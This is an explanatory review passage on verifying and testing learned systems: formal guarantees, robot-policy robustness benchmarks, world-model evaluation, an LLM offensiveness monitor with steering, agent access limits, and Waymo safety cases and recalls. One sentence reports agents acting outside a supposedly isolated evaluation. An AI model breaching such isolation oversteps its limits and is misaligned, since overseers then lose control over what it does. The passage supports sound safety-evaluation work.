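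### The dispute over guarantees for AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs of this kind to AI systems in general. The proposal has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of a promise that none will occur. The world model has to cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects.

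Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises three main objections:

- **Proofs concern symbols, not the world.** Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this gave no guarantee about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.
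- **The most serious threats are too complex to model.** Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless could require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes.
- **Nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail.** Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model that states only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees doesn't need every detail of the physics or complete data about the starting conditions. Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a backup controller if they disagree.

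In another reply, a commenter on Dickson's essay argues that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. They proposed to check narrower questions about DNA synthesis, not to predict everything an arbitrary sequence could do to a body.

Critics doubt that over-approximation would work for such problems. A comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write formally verified software but does not consider this a substitute for AI safety work.

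### Which objections apply to a narrow controller?

The objection that proofs are about models rather than real machines applies to a brake as much as to a general-purpose AI. With a brake, however, engineers can measure how well the model fits by recording the pressure, comparing it with the prediction and estimating how often the model will be wrong. Dickson is right that this produces an estimate and not a guarantee about the world, but more tests can improve the estimate.

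The objection about starting conditions is much weaker here because the proof covers every allowed starting state, so nobody needs to know the braking car's exact state. Engineers still need to know which variables matter. A model that omits ice on the road will be wrong however precisely they measure the other variables.

Complexity is mainly a problem for open-ended systems. A few variables describe a braking car, and a collision is easy to define. But a chatbot's answer can affect people in ways that nobody can list in advance, and people disagree about what counts as misinformation. An over-approximation of everything that might follow from an answer would almost certainly include some harm, so the verifier would have to return "unknown". Narrow controllers that use cameras have a milder version of this problem, because the range of possible images is also hard to describe.

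Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. For a narrow controller, a guarantee based on an invariant set can cover unlimited running time in the model. But brakes wear out and developers update software, so engineers have to keep checking that the model still matches the machine.

Monitoring can still be useful for a narrow controller that has a guarantee, because the proof holds only while the errors stay within their bounds. The commenter who mocked over-approximation went too far in arguing that a guarantee would make monitoring pointless. A monitor can check the errors while the machine runs, but whether its warning helps depends on the backup. If the policy is braking too gently, a backup controller can brake harder, but if the brakes themselves are weak, there may be nothing better to switch to.

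## Can these methods be applied to robot foundation models and language-model agents?

Methods that only require running the system still apply, but so far methods that produce proofs do not. Evaluators can sample, search and attack a robot foundation model or a language model much as they would a small controller. They cannot compute its reachable set, because nobody can write down the full state or the laws that govern it. Researchers have instead trained networks to predict where a run will lead, but these predictions are least reliable in situations missing from the training data, where evaluators need them most.

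A *robot foundation model* is a large network trained to do many tasks, often on several kinds of robot. Most are *vision-language-action models*, which take in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and output movements. They have billions of weights, while the closed-loop tools compared in 2026 handled networks of at most a thousand neurons.

Faster tools alone would not close this gap. The evaluator would still need a set of starting images that covers every kitchen, equations for how a towel folds, and a definition of failure for any instruction a person might give. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) add in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the complexity that makes such robots useful also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them.

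### Changing the scene around a standard test

Many developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for shifts in object positions that are too small to see. A score above 90% therefore measures performance in states very close to the training data.

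*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time and retested ten models. The table gives success rates in percent for four of these models.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Robot's starting pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
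| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

Some of these changes are large. For example, the camera could be up to twice as far away, which may never happen to a robot whose camera is bolted to its frame. The results for the starting pose are harder to dismiss, because any interrupted task can leave the arm in an unusual position.

The fairly good scores for reworded instructions are misleading, because a policy that ignores its instructions can pass a test that only rewords them. On one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a robot reached for a bottle of salad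 dressing after it had been removed. With the bottle present, the robot picked it up even when the instruction was a string of random letters.

Testing one change at a time also overstates how robust the models are. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT and found that performance was consistently worse than it would be if the two effects were independent. If each change alone left 80% of the successes, both together would leave less than 64%. The walking robot that fell only under two simultaneous disturbances had a similar weakness.

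More varied training data helped with some changes much more than with others. After further training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose changed.

Newer models do much better on the same tests. The best model that Fei and colleagues tested without this extra training succeeded in 69.6% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, while *E0.5* (2026) reports 88.8%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 96.2% with changed starting poses. The standard test still misses much of the remaining weakness. The model in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) failed 1% of the original tasks and 17.5% of the altered ones. Averages also don't show how success falls as the changes get harder. For the model in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), it fell from 90.5% at the easiest of five levels to 56.3% at the hardest.

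A model that scores well on one set of changes may not score well on another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models with 22 disturbances at three strengths, including sensor faults and late commands. The models' average success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. One of the seven, π0.5, scored 62.7%, whereas *ΔWAM* reports 85.7% for it on LIBERO-Plus. Differences in the trained versions and test procedures may explain part of the gap.

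Delay was again a serious problem. When commands arrived late, the models kept on average only 48% of their normal success rate, compared with 70% when some commands were lost. Even the mildest form of competing content added to an instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success almost to zero. So the wording can affect this model's behaviour, even though the model often fails to do what the instruction asks.

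These percentages depend on the mix of changes the designers chose, so they are not failure rates for a real kitchen.

### What a success rate leaves out

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the two best entries in a 2025 competition on simulated household chores. The competition's score is the share of sub-goals that hold at the end of a run, such as "the mixer is in the cabinet", regardless of how the robot achieved them.

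They reran the winning model with the published weights and random seeds. On three of the 50 tasks, the result differed from the published one by more than 27 percentage points. They suspect that the simulator varies slightly from run to run, for example in how it draws shadows, and that the model is sensitive to such details. If so, repeating a test with the same settings doesn't reproduce the same rollout, and the evaluator needs many runs to measure the model's performance from even one starting state.

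Eight robotics experts then watched 500 recordings of the winning model. Failed grasps were the most common problem, but the robot also made errors that would be hard to anticipate in any list of failures, such as putting a chicken on the shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge.

Rasouli and colleagues also proposed a stricter score, which doesn't count a sub-goal if the robot drops a fragile object on the way or leaves a container tilted by more than 30°. In one run, three of four sub-goals were met at the end, but the robot had dropped the mixer, so the score fell from 0.75 to 0.50. Across 20 tasks, the winner's average fell only from 0.256 to 0.239.

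That small drop understates how often the winner committed violations. The winner mishandled the objects it was supposed to move in 17 of the 20 tasks, but it often failed the sub-goal anyway and so had no points to lose. Many runs also ended before the robot had much chance to break anything. A more capable robot would get further into each task, so it could commit violations more often even as its success rate rises.

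### Testing robots inside generated video

Real trials are slow, and some are too dangerous to run. An alternative is to run the policy in a *video world model*, a network that predicts the next camera images from the current images and the robot's next movements. The policy chooses its next movements from the predicted images, and the world model then predicts the images that follow, so the policy runs in a closed loop without a robot.

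*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared such a loop with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. The world model ranked the policies correctly on familiar tasks, but it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. The team then edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, distracting toys or a new background, and recreated the same scenes with real props. For one policy, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86 across these kinds of change. With so few kinds of change, this correlation could be due to chance.

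The world model also helped find specific failures. In one generated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team reproduced both failures with real props. As with the replayed aircraft collisions, the evidence for these failures therefore no longer depends on the model's accuracy.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, report a correlation of 0.95 with real success over 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. For *PlayWorld* (2026), the figure is 0.88. But correlation only measures whether high predictions go with high real values. The line that Wang and colleagues fitted to their results is

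predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points

By this formula, a policy that always fails would appear to succeed about 10% of the time, partly because the world model can show a missed grasp as a successful lift. Before the team added simulated failures to the training data, the figure was 18%, even though the correlation was already 0.93.

World models often learn mainly from successful demonstrations, which show little of what happens when a grasp fails. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared world models with a conventional simulator and found that two of the world models systematically overestimated success, especially for weaker policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states.

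Errors also build up, because each generated clip is the starting point for the next. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *GigaWorld-1* that world models that were convincing for the first few seconds often drifted later, with objects changing identity. Some popular measures of video quality favoured the world models that were worst as evaluators, since a motionless video looks perfectly stable. The Gemini team's episodes lasted only eight seconds, and in one an object appeared from nowhere.

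*WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and reports that getting the success rate right did not ensure that they reproduced how policies fail or the conditions under which success turns into failure. An evaluator needs to know those conditions to map an untested region.

### Reachable sets in a compressed state

World models usually compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and predict how those numbers change. This provides something like the state and the law of motion that a backward calculation needs. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on robot data, taught a classifier to recognise failures in the latent state, and used both to learn an approximate Hamilton-Jacobi value function. The resulting filter could keep a robot arm from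 spilling the contents of a bag, a failure that is easy to see but hard to write as an equation.

The calculation is reliable only where the latent model is accurate. If every recording shows the arm moving slowly, the model will still predict a next state for a fast swing, and it may wrongly predict that the bag stays full. The value function assumes the best available command, so it will select the fast swing whenever that wrong prediction looks safer than the correct ones. The calculation therefore tends to select commands whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

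One remedy is to measure the model's uncertainty, for example by training several copies and checking whether they agree, and to treat very uncertain states as failures. This makes the filter more cautious but gives no guarantee, because all the copies can make the same mistake. The compression can also discard something that matters, such as a small tear in the bag.

### Text as the state

A language model fits the definition of a dynamical system surprisingly well. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt. At each step, the model gives every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, a probability. The program picks one and adds it to the end:

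x(t+1) = x(t) followed by y(t), with y(t) drawn from π(x(t))

This description is exact as long as the weights stay fixed, but it makes exhaustive analysis infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. Tokens are also discrete, so a test result for one text need not hold for even the most similar texts. For example, adding the word "not" can reverse a text's meaning.

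Choosing tokens at random causes the same problem as random choice in robot policies. In its basic form, it makes every text reachable from every prompt, including harmful ones, so it is more useful to estimate how likely a harmful text is. If the program always picks the most probable token, each prompt leads to exactly one response, and the reachable set depends on which prompts users may write.

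Bhargava and colleagues (2023) studied that dependence in *What's the Magic Word?*, treating the prompt as a control input. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten extra tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. They succeeded more than 97% of the time for the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model had ranked highest. Some short prompts made the least likely token the most likely.

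Each prompt that Bhargava and colleagues found proves that one output is reachable, but their search can miss prompts that work, so these percentages are lower bounds. They also proved an upper limit on how much prompts can affect self-attention, one component of language models, but this limit does not extend to the behaviour of a whole model.

The dynamical view also raises the question of whether harmful text is an attractor. Suppose a harmful plan has 100 steps, and a model would normally have a 1% chance of carrying out each one. If the steps were independent, the chance of completing the plan would be 10⁻²⁰⁰. But each step becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the steps may not be independent. If the first harmful step makes all the later ones certain, the chance is 1%. An evaluator can test for this by starting runs from texts that already contain a harmful step and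 measuring how often the model returns to safe behaviour. The argument is only a hypothesis, and models may differ.

### Predicting an offensive reply before it appears

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, adapted the backward reachable set to language models. Their method, BRT-Align, works as follows:

1. Represent the state by an *embedding*, the list of numbers that the model's 20th layer computes for the latest token.
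2. Score the text at each step with ℓ = 0.5 − c, where c is the probability that the text is offensive, according to a classifier trained on tweets. A score of zero or less counts as a failure.
3. Train a small network to predict V, the lowest score from that point to the end of the response. As in the earlier backward calculations, V at one step is the lower of ℓ and the next step's V.
4. While the model writes, compute V for each new token. If V is zero or negative, give a warning.
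5. To steer the model, try random small changes to the embedding whenever V falls below a threshold, and keep the change with the highest V.

On the Llama2-7b model, the monitor flagged 98.5% of the responses that turned out to be offensive and passed 75% of the others. The first warning came on average 7 to 12 tokens into the response, depending on the model. Two previous methods failed on Llama2-7b because one flagged almost every response and the other flagged almost none.

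False alarms could still be a problem in use. About 14% of Llama2-7b's responses to one set of test prompts were offensive. If the monitor were as accurate on those prompts as before, it would give about 139 correct warnings and 215 false ones per 1,000 responses.

Steering worked less reliably than detection. Depending on the model, it produced an acceptable response to 54% to 85% of the prompts that would otherwise have led to an offensive one. The classifier that judged these results had also been used to train V, so some of the improvement may come from text that merely gets past the classifier. Some responses also stopped making sense. In one, steering replaced a question that had led to a description of sexual violence with a question about how it feels to be a snowstorm.

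BRT-Align gives a prediction, although the mathematics behind it describes a guarantee. If V were exact, a negative value would mean that an offensive response is certain, but the learned V is an approximation trained on a sample of prompts. The state is also incomplete, because one embedding cannot hold everything in the preceding text, and two texts with nearly the same embedding may continue differently. The method also assumes that the language model always picks the most probable token.

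The definition of failure is also narrow. A classifier trained on tweets might not flag politely worded instructions for making a weapon as offensive, and Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that misinformation and other harms would need different classifiers. Sampling fresh prompts would give a statistical bound on the failures the monitor misses, but the bound wouldn't apply to prompts that people choose deliberately to get harmful answers.

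### An agent's reachable set includes its environment

A language-model *agent* can also run programs, edit files, send messages or browse the web. Its output changes a computer, and the computer's response becomes part of its next input, so the text so far no longer determines what happens next. If two agents with identical conversations run the same command, they can get different results and then act differently because one file differs between their machines.

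The state of a language-model agent has to include every file, account and service that the agent can read or change. Anything that other people or agents write there counts as a disturbance. The set of starting states also grows, because an agent may leave notes that it reads in its next session. Tests that always begin with a clean machine do not cover those starting states.

Engineers can still make a crude over-approximation by assuming that the model can output any text. The agent's possible actions then depend only on the surrounding software. If its account can read a database but not write to it, no output can delete a record. Engineers can check such access rules without analysing the network, much as a control envelope lets them prove safety before they have chosen a controller.

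For an agent that can send email, however, the result would be "unknown", because the agent could send a harmful email. Removing the permission would settle the question but make the agent less useful.

The analysis also depends on whether the real software enforces the limits that the evaluator assumes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had acted outside a supposedly isolated evaluation. The assumption of isolation needs testing on the real machine, just as the assumed strength of a car's brakes does.

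## How do safety cases deal with what was not tested?

In a safety case, developers state which untested situations a proof covers, which rest on a statistical estimate, and which they assume will never occur. In case the safety case is wrong, they can also restrict where the system operates, monitor it while it runs, and keep a simpler controller ready to take over. Each of these measures can fail. Waymo's robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in 2025, and most of the incidents that the US regulator counted happened after a software fix.

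### From evidence to a claim

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence or a stated assumption.

For the always-braking car, the claim could be that it never hits a stopped obstacle.

| Situation | What supports the claim |
|---|---|
| No brake delay | A barrier certificate that covers every allowed start |
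| Delay of up to 0.75 s, start at least 65 m away | A certificate that includes the delay |
| Delay of up to 0.75 s, start 60 to 65 m away | Nothing, because some of these runs end in a collision |
| Brakes slow the car by less than 4 m/s² | Random brake tests, which limit how often this happens |
| Delay of more than 0.75 s | An assumption that it never happens |

The proof covers the infinitely many untested states in the first row. The state that every test missed, 45 m away at 20 m/s, is in the third row, so the developers have to change the policy or forbid those starts. In the fourth row, the claim weakens from "never" to "rarely". The last row is the easiest to overlook, because tests that never include a longer delay can't contradict it.

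*When and How Severely* (2026) outlines a safety argument that a learned driving planner with noisy sensors stays within its operating conditions in each of six traffic scenarios. The evidence includes a noise limit for each scenario, with a confidence interval, and an estimate of how often noise leads to severe changes in behaviour. A single noise limit for all six scenarios would have been stricter than necessary in four of them. The severity ratings still need to be linked to actual collisions or traffic violations.

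### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Carmakers can base their argument on ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), an international standard better known as ISO 21448. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera works but the software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. ISO (2022) notes that this kind of weakness is particularly relevant to machine learning. An older standard covers faults such as a camera that stops working.

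The standard divides scenarios into four groups, which call for different work.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm that the car handles it safely | Change the system or restrict its use, then test again |
| Unknown | Add it to the known scenarios if it turns up | Search for it, and show that the risk from those still undiscovered is acceptable |

An untested scenario can still be a known one. For example, developers may know that brakes can respond late but never test it.

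Under ISO 21448, developers have to show that the remaining risk meets a criterion they set beforehand (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). They do not have to find every unknown hazardous scenario. The recommended methods include exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period.

One example is a car whose emergency braking system sometimes brakes for no reason, so the car behind may hit it. The criterion is that this must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If people drive M kilometres a year and have A such collisions, the benchmark is one collision per M/A kilometres.

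Suppose the acceptable rate of unnecessary braking is one case per million kilometres. If cases occur independently and at a constant rate, the rule of three requires about 3 million kilometres of driving without one. Such a test would also cover unknown causes, although it would not identify them. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the test distance and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

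The 2022 edition also added a requirement to monitor cars after release, partly to check whether the developers' estimate of the remaining risk was right.

### Guidance for aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers traditionally trace each safety requirement to the lines of code that implement it. A neural network has no such lines, because its behaviour depends on all its learned weights together. SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 to address this.

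ARP6983, also called ED-324, is the main guideline from SAE International and EUROCAE on developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. Their presentation to the US aviation regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE also lists a paper on reinforcement learning, with a target of June 2027, that will examine gaps in the guideline. Many control policies are trained with reinforcement learning, so guidance suited to them may come later.

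### Restricting where the system operates

The most direct way to deal with an untested region is to keep the system out of it. If the braking car is only allowed to start 65 m or more from the obstacle, a delay of up to 0.75 s can no longer leave it 45 m away at 20 m/s.

Waymo used this approach twice in 2026. On April 20, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but only slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for road vehicles. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

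In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix.

A restriction works only if someone can tell in advance when it applies. Weather rules can keep a car off the road before a forecast storm, but not before a flood from a burst water main, which isn't forecast.

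### Watching for departures

A *runtime monitor* checks during operation whether the system still meets the conditions that its safety case assumes. In one project that Farrell and colleagues describe, a monitor checked the distance between a warehouse robot and a human worker. In another, engineers deliberately introduced faults into a robot arm that grasps space debris, and monitors detected them. This is good evidence that the monitors catch those types of fault, but it doesn't show that they would catch a fault nobody thought of.

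An *out-of-distribution detector* is a more general monitor that measures how much the current observation differs from the training data. It can warn about an unfamiliar scene without a list of possible faults. But it may also flag harmless scenes and miss dangerous ones that look familiar, as when the braking car is 45 m away and moving slightly faster than in any test.

Detection is also useless without a suitable response. Waymo's car noticed the flood and still drove on.

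### A safety filter, step by step

A safety filter combines a monitor with a backup controller. Suppose the braking car is 45 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. Its policy brakes at 4 m/s², which would end in a collision, but the tyres allow 5 m/s². Every 0.1 seconds, the filter does the following:

1. Estimate the distance and speed.
2. Get the policy's command.
3. Predict where that command would put the car 0.1 seconds later.
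4. Check whether the backup, which brakes at 5 m/s², could still stop the car from there. It needs v²/10 metres.
5. If it could, carry out the policy's command. Otherwise, let the backup brake now.

The filter leaves the policy in control for 1.4 seconds, when the car is 20.9 m from the obstacle and moving at 14.4 m/s. If the policy kept braking for another 0.1 seconds, the car would be 19.5 m away at 14 m/s, and the backup would need 19.6 m to stop it. The backup therefore takes over and stops the car about 20 cm short of the obstacle.

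Each command that the filter approves leads to a state from which the backup can stop the car, so the backup can always still stop it at the next check. The developers can therefore leave the policy unproven and verify only the backup, the prediction and the check, which are much simpler than a neural network.

But all of these depend on timing and accurate measurement. If the backup takes half a second to engage, the car hits the obstacle at 3.4 m/s. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 2 m, the backup engages 0.8 seconds too late and the car hits the obstacle at 4.3 m/s. Paudel and Borquez's simulated car also collided in most runs when its filter treated the estimated state as exact.

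Sometimes no safe action is left. If a van pulls out of a driveway 20 m ahead of a car moving at 20 m/s, the car will hit it at 14 m/s even under the hardest braking, so the filter can only reduce the damage. The filter would have prevented the collision by slowing the car before it reached the driveway, but only if the developers had included such vans in the operating conditions.

A backup also needs somewhere safe to take the system. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. A car can usually stop, and it can then ask a person for help. Asking for help works for one car but may not work for a whole fleet at once. During a power cut in California in December 2025, Waymo cars at dark traffic lights asked remote staff to confirm that they could proceed. By about 5 pm there were far more requests than usual, and replies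 slowed.

### Waymo and the school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus but then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about the incident. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

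Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its software had long included a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a Waymo car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and drove it on to clear the way.

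Waymo's monitoring first detected a case on September 22. In October, its engineers found the cause while investigating why the cars were passing stopped school buses more often. They changed the software so that waiting for the bus takes priority over clearing the way. After validating the change, Waymo installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

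The recall report doesn't establish whether Waymo had tested this situation, and Waymo did not describe its testing before the August release. The software already had features for school buses, and the company must already have been recording such events to notice a rise. It may have tested stopped buses without creating the conditions in which the software determines that the car is in the way. It may also have tested them with the earlier software, which predicted other road users' behaviour differently.

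NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for every test and simulation related to the behaviour, and for how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The number of encounters matters because crash statistics would not have shown the problem at all, and citations per mile make it look very rare. There were 12 citations in about two months, or roughly one per 1.5 million miles, but most of those miles involved no stopped school bus and not every violation led to a citation.

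Waymo dates the defect to the August release, but there may have been other causes. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before the release, this defect could not have caused them.

Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by November and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had done so. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo declined the district's request because it believed its software changes were sufficient. After the flood, by contrast, Waymo restricted operation first and then worked on the repair.

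On January 12, 2026, about two months after the fix, another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

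The car had stopped correctly and recognised that it needed help, so the failure was in the handover. ISO 21448 explicitly covers remote assistance, and a test of the driving software alone would not have included the worker's mistake.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. This shows that the problem continued, but not that it became more frequent, because the affected software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total count is not public and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.
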